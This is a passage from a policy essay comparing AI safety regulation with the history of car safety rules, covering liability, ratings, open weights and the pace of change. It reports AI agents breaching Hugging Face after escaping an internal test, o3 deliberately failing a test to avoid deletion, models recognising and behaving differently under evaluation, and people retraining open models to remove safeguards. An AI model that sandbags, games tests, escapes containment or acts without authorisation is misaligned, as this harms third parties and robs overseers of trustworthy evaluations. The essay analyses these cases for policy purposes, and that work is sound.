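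Companies that want to keep a costly safeguard also have a reason to ask for a law that binds their competitors. Askell and colleagues describe how Microsoft asked for such a law on facial recognition. In 2026 Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill that would require the largest AI developers to test their models, accept outside reviews and report serious incidents. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind the bill covers only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

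We would expect this from a company that wants to be safer than competition allows. But the bill would override some state laws, and the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a very large and foreseeable near-term risk. Anthropic would also benefit from these limits on regulation, so the proposal isn't clear evidence of its motives.

The prediction would be wrong if several leading companies kept an expensive safeguard for people who aren't their customers, even while losing business to a competitor without it. They would have to keep it for years, with no law requiring it and no recent incident putting pressure on them. A single pause right after an incident or a single broken promise can't settle the question.

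### Visible harm will come before mandates

Americans had been dying in cars for decades before Congress passed the auto safety act in 1966. If AI followed the same pattern, governments would wait for harm that everyone could see before requiring safeguards.

The breach at Hugging Face at first seems to confirm this. Two days after OpenAI disclosed it, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, presents the bill as a response to the incident. But several rules and proposals were older:

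| Rule or proposal | Date | Before or after the July 2026 breach |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for developers of general-purpose AI models | August 2025 | Before |
| New York's RAISE Act | Final by April 2026, effective January 2027 | Before |
| Draft of the Great American AI Act | June 2026 | Before |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 23, 2026 | After |
| EU power to enforce its duties | August 2, 2026 | After, but on an existing schedule |
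| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | After |

The European duties come from the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that they require developers of the riskiest models to test them, reduce their dangers and report serious incidents. New York had also finished its law on the most advanced models before the breach, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). These laws refute the strict version of the prediction.

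Lawmakers also acted on AI while its harm was still small compared with road deaths. As of early November 2026, Baker Botts had found no disclosed AI incident that caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

A weaker version holds up better, namely that visible harm speeds up new proposals and makes governments use the powers they already have. In November, 26 House members, including seven Republicans, started an AI safety caucus. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, quotes the caucus's founders citing the July breach and Anthropic's incidents as reasons for Congress to act.

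Europe's first use of its enforcement powers is harder to attribute to the breach. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent formal requests for information on August 29, less than a month after those powers took effect. Some requests were about safety, but more than 30 went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data, an issue unrelated to escaped agents. The Commission's later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic were specifically about the incidents.

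Other federal bills had different origins. The FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports, grew out of the June draft, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Crowell & Moring date the act to June, which is probably too early because its bill number is higher than that of the kill-switch bill from July 23. People familiar with a bipartisan Senate bill said an Anthropic researcher's resignation had largely motivated it, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The resignation came after the breach, but it was a warning about future harm.

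The kill-switch bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. The bill would apply to systems that a company offers to others, and to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. That breach, in July, began in an internal test with a model that OpenAI had not released.

Europe has a similar problem, because some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says the law doesn't apply during testing, but does once a model escapes the test and affects the European market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question of whether the Act applies. The Commission's interpretation is sensible, since the harm to a victim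 is the same even if the agent came from a laboratory, but a court may not accept it.

Governments also have to find out about harm before they can respond to it. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and some of those organizations may not have known about it until then. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, said in November that companies had been filing reports but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

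In September, a European Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had filed no formal report on one incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Act requires companies to report "serious" incidents but doesn't make entirely clear how serious an incident must be. If visible harm leads to mandates, a company has a reason to interpret this requirement narrowly.

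American voters want stricter AI rules than Congress has passed. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that four in five Americans would keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development, and that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly. Some of them presumably use the most capable AI system they can afford. This is no more inconsistent than declining to buy a car with a softer hood while voting for a law that requires one.

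The Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November, have promised more oversight of AI companies, but President Trump opposes binding rules and could veto them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united party would need up to 31 more representatives and 11 more senators.

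The new Congress may therefore provide a test of the weaker version of the prediction. If it ends in January 2029 without any binding safety rule for advanced AI, despite more incidents like July's, visible harm will have prompted less regulation than the prediction implies. A strong federal mandate passed mainly because of forecasts, after a long period without incidents, would also count against the prediction.

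### Ratings will improve what buyers care about

For twelve years Euro NCAP gave cars separate scores for protecting occupants and pedestrians, and carmakers mostly improved the occupant scores. Public safety ratings for AI will probably have the same effect. Companies will raise their scores for reliability or privacy, but do little to raise a separate score for protecting third parties unless something else rewards them for it.

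This prediction has the least evidence so far. The score OpenAI promoted at its November launch was for professional work, as expected. But a company's choice of which good score to advertise doesn't show whether a bad safety score would have changed the product.

Arbel expects more from ratings. He proposes a public leaderboard showing which companies solve recognized safety problems first, and argues that status motivates AI researchers at least as much as money. He cites the Baldrige Award, which the US government created to improve the quality of American products. The award carries no cash prize, yet a federally commissioned study estimated its benefits at about 820 times its cost.

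However, most of the Baldrige gains came from companies improving how they worked, which helped the companies and presumably their customers. Softer hoods, which protect pedestrians, helped neither carmakers nor their customers. Arbel's other example is a federal program that recognizes employers with safe workplaces. Its members' injury rates are about half their industry's average, but safer employers are also more likely to join, and employers have their own reasons to keep workers healthy.

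Arbel's argument about researchers is more promising, because AI companies compete for a small number of them. If good researchers refused to work for a company that scored poorly on protecting strangers, the company could have a reason to improve its score even if no customer read it. Car buyers never gave carmakers such a reason to improve their pedestrian scores.

He also argues that companies can't reliably fake prestige. But Volkswagen had a reputation for clean diesels until road tests showed how much they polluted. And if safety test scores tend to rise with a model's general ability, a company could raise its scores by building a more powerful model, without adding protection for strangers.

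Euro NCAP got better results after it began counting pedestrian protection toward a car's overall star rating. An AI rating could likewise withhold its top grade from any system whose agents failed a test of staying out of strangers' computers. Governments could then buy only systems with the top grade, much as Arbel suggests rewarding safer companies with government contracts.

The clearest test would be to publish two scores for the same models over several years, one for protecting the user's files and data and one for protecting strangers. The testers would have to adjust both for general ability. If the score for strangers improved as fast as the score for users, without a law, purchasing rule or combined grade encouraging it, the prediction would be wrong.

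## Where the comparison between cars and AI fails

The predictions drawn from cars assume that AI companies face roughly the same pressures carmakers faced. AI companies have more reason than carmakers to protect strangers in some ways and less in others.

### Control after the sale

A carmaker that finds a fault has to ask owners to bring their cars in, and many never do. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can change the model for every customer at once. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal to base access to a model on its capabilities, lists other things such a company can do, such as looking for unusual activity, cutting off a customer or withdrawing the model. Customers can't remove the safeguards, as some car owners did with exhaust controls, because they don't have a copy of the model.

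Hosting an AI model makes third-party protection more likely than it was for cars, mainly by making it cheaper, though it doesn't increase buyers' demand for it. A host can also weaken a safeguard quickly, while a carmaker can't remove the soft hoods from cars it has already sold.

Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer then has about as much control over each copy as a carmaker has over a used car. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes some partial substitutes for that control. Developers can embed a fingerprint that links modified copies to the original, or infer how people misuse the downloaded model from how they misuse similar hosted ones, but neither method lets developers stop the misuse.

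Third-party protection is less likely to survive in a published model than in a car, partly because people can copy the model. An owner who removes a catalytic converter affects one car, but someone who removes a model's safeguards can give the altered model to everybody. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have already retrained thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards. In the tampering rule *k* > *r* + *p* × *F*, the cost of removal, *r*, falls to almost nothing once one person has done the work, and the chance of being caught, *p*, is probably tiny too.

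Published weights also let people use models privately, adapt them to languages that large companies neglect, and study them without the developer's permission. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes keeping these benefits for less capable models and restricting only the most capable. That seems a reasonable compromise, but it works only if the published models can't do the most dangerous things.

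### Buyers with more to lose

A household that buys an SUV will rarely pay the full cost of a death it causes. Many buyers of AI are companies, which have customers who can leave and assets that a court can seize. Such a company should value a safeguard for strangers more than a household would, at least when its own agent might do the harm. Fleet buyers had a similar effect in the car market. When BHP required five-star vehicles for its workers, it was probably also buying softer hoods, which protect pedestrians.

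Insurance could strengthen or weaken this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm's AI agent does an average of $300 of damage a year to strangers, that the firm has to pay for it, and that a $100 safeguard would reduce the damage to $50. An insurer that can recognize the safeguard might charge $250 less, so the firm would gain $150 by adopting it. If the insurer can't tell safe agents from dangerous ones, it will charge every firm the same, and the firm will lose $100 by adopting the safeguard. An uninsured firm would have more reason to adopt it, because it would save the $250 itself.

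Car insurers can learn from huge numbers of crashes, while insurers of AI agents have few known incidents to learn from, and the agents change every few months.

Companies may not be much better than households at judging what they buy. Askell and colleagues include private companies and public institutions among the buyers with little information about AI safety. They point out that waiting to see which systems fail after release leaves the public exposed in the meantime. A large company can at least demand test results or hire an expert to read them.

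On the whole, having companies as buyers makes protection for strangers more likely with AI than it was with cars. The effect is much weaker for deliberate misuse, because an honest firm generally won't have to compensate the victims when a criminal uses the same model it uses.

### Victims who can sue

AI companies will probably fear the firms their agents harm more than carmakers feared pedestrians. A pedestrian who sues over a stiff hood has to show that a softer one would have reduced the injury. A firm whose computers an AI agent has broken into may have records of exactly what the agent did, along with lawyers and a trade association.

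The first big case gives this only limited support. Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI over the July 2026 breach. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said it lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power as compensation, according to Playtech.ro's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. A private deal might be a good outcome for Hugging Face, but it would set no precedent for later victims.

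Instead, a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in a California court that September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's argument that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do. LASST wants the court to bar those agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the case has no merit.

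LASST acknowledges that the agents never attacked it. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, the injury LASST claims is that it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the breach. This is a much weaker position than Hugging Face would have had, so a court might dismiss the case without deciding whether a developer is liable for its agents.

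Organized victims also have their own interests. Delangue said the incident showed that companies should solve AI safety in the open, with broad access to AI for defenders. He may be right, but Hugging Face's business is helping people share AI models, so it is unlikely to lobby for restrictions on sharing them.

Victims like Hugging Face still make protection somewhat more likely than it was for pedestrians, because a few large lawsuits could cost an AI company a lot of money. But this helps only when the victims are organizations that can trace the harm. The victims of AI-assisted fraud or a biological attack would be as dispersed as pedestrians, and many would never learn which model the attacker had used.

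### Failures that allow no second attempt

A fatal car crash is terrible, but it harms few people relative to a whole society, and such crashes are common enough to study. Pastor could compare thousands of German crashes and estimate how much protection one extra point on a pedestrian test corresponded to. When airbags killed children, regulators changed the crash test and deaths fell. An AI failure that killed millions of people, or left an AI system permanently outside human control, might not leave anyone able to make such corrections.

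A good record would also provide little reassurance. If the chance of a catastrophe is *q* each year, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If the annual risk of a catastrophe were 26%, there would still be about a 5% chance of ten years in a row without one. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten years without a catastrophe would therefore rule out only annual risks above about 26%, which is far more than anyone would accept.

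Guerreiro and colleagues have a version of their model for this situation, in which nobody can test an AI system before its release and nobody can reverse the release. The developer chooses the system's novelty, *ℓ*, meaning how far it departs from existing ones. More novelty makes the system more useful but also makes its effects on other people more uncertain. To take an invented case, suppose usefulness is √*ℓ*, expected harm to each person is *ℓ*², and development is free. The developer counts only its own share of the harm and chooses the *ℓ* that maximizes

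√*ℓ* − *ℓ*²

The best choice for society maximizes

√*ℓ* − (*N* + 1) × *ℓ*²

where *N* is the number of households. With 999 households, the developer chooses a novelty of about 0.4, while the best level is about 0.004, a hundred times lower. A legal cap on novelty would solve the problem in this version of the model, although a real regulator would have to guess where to set it.

A catastrophe would hit buyers too, but choosing a system with a safeguard against it gives a buyer little protection, because one buyer's choice hardly affects the risk. Suppose a buyer would pay $10,000 to remove a one-in-1,000 chance of dying in an AI disaster, and that 100 million buyers contribute equally to that chance. Choosing the safer system is then worth a hundredth of a cent to the buyer. GM's emissions kit had the same problem, because the air its buyer breathed depended mostly on other people's cars.

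People who doubt these scenarios can cite the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped write. It concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. It also said that it is unclear how much practical obstacles still hold back people who want to make biological weapons. If AI improves gradually, smaller failures should come first and give warning, as the July breach did. Askell and colleagues take the dangers of racing seriously, but they wrote that the case for progress sudden enough to end the race is speculative.

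The doubters also have a point about the risk of acting early. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma": rules made too soon may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. The British law that once required a person to walk ahead of road locomotives with a red flag is an example of the first mistake.

These are good reasons not to treat catastrophe as certain or imminent. They are weaker reasons to forgo precautions, because the expert report drew on evidence from before December 2025 and a small failure may not resemble the large one that follows it. Either way, the market is less likely to supply this kind of protection than it was softer hoods, whose benefits researchers could at least measure.

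### Tests that AI models can recognize

If a laboratory fires the same headform at the same kind of hood twice, it should get about the same result, and the hood can't react to being tested. AI models can pick up signs that they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result.

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test with a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that o3 worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score, although nobody had instructed it to preserve itself. Because the setup was artificial, the test shows that such behavior can happen, but not how common it is.

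*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can recognize tests. It showed them 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one transcript of each kind, the model rates the one from a test as more test-like 89% of the time. In each of the three families of hosted models, the newest model scored highest.

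Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they measured whether models have the ability, not whether they use it unprompted. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Reading a model's answers doesn't reliably show whether it has detected that it is being tested. According to O'Brien, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

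*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six models with published weights. In all six, this activity differed between test questions and real conversations, yet at least 94% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had detected a test. The internal difference may partly reflect style, because the test questions came from standard collections and the conversations from ordinary users. That hardly matters to a regulator if a model can use style to detect tests.

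Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect the emissions test. An AI developer could also cheat deliberately, for example by training a model on the test questions. But Heidari and colleagues found the internal difference in two models before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, which suggests it can arise unintentionally. Investigators who suspect a defeat device can look for the code and the people who ordered it. With an AI model, there may be no such code and nobody who ordered it, and an honest developer may believe a misleading test result.

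Safety ratings are less reliable for AI models that can recognize a test, which makes third-party protection less likely than it was for cars. Euro NCAP could require a softer hood for the fifth star because a hood that passed the test was also softer on the road. If an AI model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, a buyer can pay for a top-rated model and strangers may still get no protection.

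Safeguards that protect the buyer suffer less from this problem. A firm will soon notice if its agent keeps corrupting customer records, regardless of how the agent scored on tests, but it will probably never find out whether the model would help somebody else make a weapon.

O'Brien recommends giving outside evaluators access to a model's internal workings and monitoring models more closely after release. Monitoring is the closest equivalent to the road tests that exposed Volkswagen, but it works much better for hosted models than for published ones.

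### How fast AI changes

Car rules have usually taken years to write and more years to take effect:

| Rule or test | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Typical interval between Euro NCAP updates | 2 years |
| American hood standard, from proposal to earliest general deadline | 5 years |
| American automatic restraints, from proposal to all new cars | About 20 years |
| European pedestrian tests, from first working group to first legal requirement | 23 years |
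| European windshield tests, from experts' warning to first legal requirement | 26 years |

According to the *International AI Safety Report*, by the end of 2025 AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. A year earlier the figure was under ten minutes, so task length had at least tripled. If it kept tripling every year, it would grow ninefold between two Euro NCAP updates and more than 200-fold in the five years the American hood standard needs.

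More recent figures are higher, but they are based on a looser standard, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. In May 2026, METR estimated this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

Neither measure shows how dangerous a model is, and models that do well on long programming tasks still fail at some simple ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, progress before 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically, so a five-year extrapolation is little more than an illustration. Even so, a rule that took as long as the pedestrian tests did would apply to systems very different from the ones its drafters had studied.

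Faster progress also speeds up competition. In the earlier example, a safer design with a 5% disadvantage fell from half the market to 37% in ten rounds. If each round is a model year, that decline takes ten years. If AI companies release a new model every three months, it takes two and a half years, which leaves lawmakers less time to protect the safeguard.

AI's faster pace has some advantages for safety. A better hood reaches the road only as people replace their cars, while a company hosting an AI model can give every user a safer version on the same day. Governments have also moved faster on AI than they did on cars. The European Union's duties for developers began less than three years after ChatGPT's launch. A general duty to test for serious dangers should stay useful longer than a detailed test like the one for hoods. But on balance, the faster pace probably makes developers less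 likely to protect third parties on their own, because competition starts eroding a costly safeguard immediately, while evidence of harm takes time to collect.

### Harm across borders

A car has to meet the rules of the country where it is sold, and most of the people it injures are in that country. An AI agent can break into a computer in a country where its developer has no customers. That country can't threaten to keep the product off its market, and its citizens may struggle to sue a foreign company. Open-weight models are even harder to regulate because, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out, they often pass through several developers in different jurisdictions before they reach a user.

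The market ignored harm to strangers even when they lived in the same city as the buyer, so borders don't change the adoption condition. But they do make third-party protection less likely, because they weaken both the lawsuits and threats of regulation that made companies care and a government's reasons to act. For example, if a $200 hood is worth $20 to buyers and prevents $400 of harm to others, $300 of it to foreigners, a government that counts only its own citizens sees a benefit of $120 ($20 to buyers and $100 to others). It therefore decides against a mandate that would be worthwhile for the world.

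Cars can also harm people in countries where they aren't sold, because their carbon dioxide warms those countries too. Strict rules in one large market can also help people elsewhere, as when European hood tests gave Americans softer hoods on models sold in both markets. An AI company that sells the same model everywhere might likewise build it to the strictest rules, but only if it wants customers in the country that wrote them.

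Governments could agree on common rules for AI, as they did for car hoods. The hood standard took more than six years from when its working group first met, and the United States had still not adopted it by October 2026.
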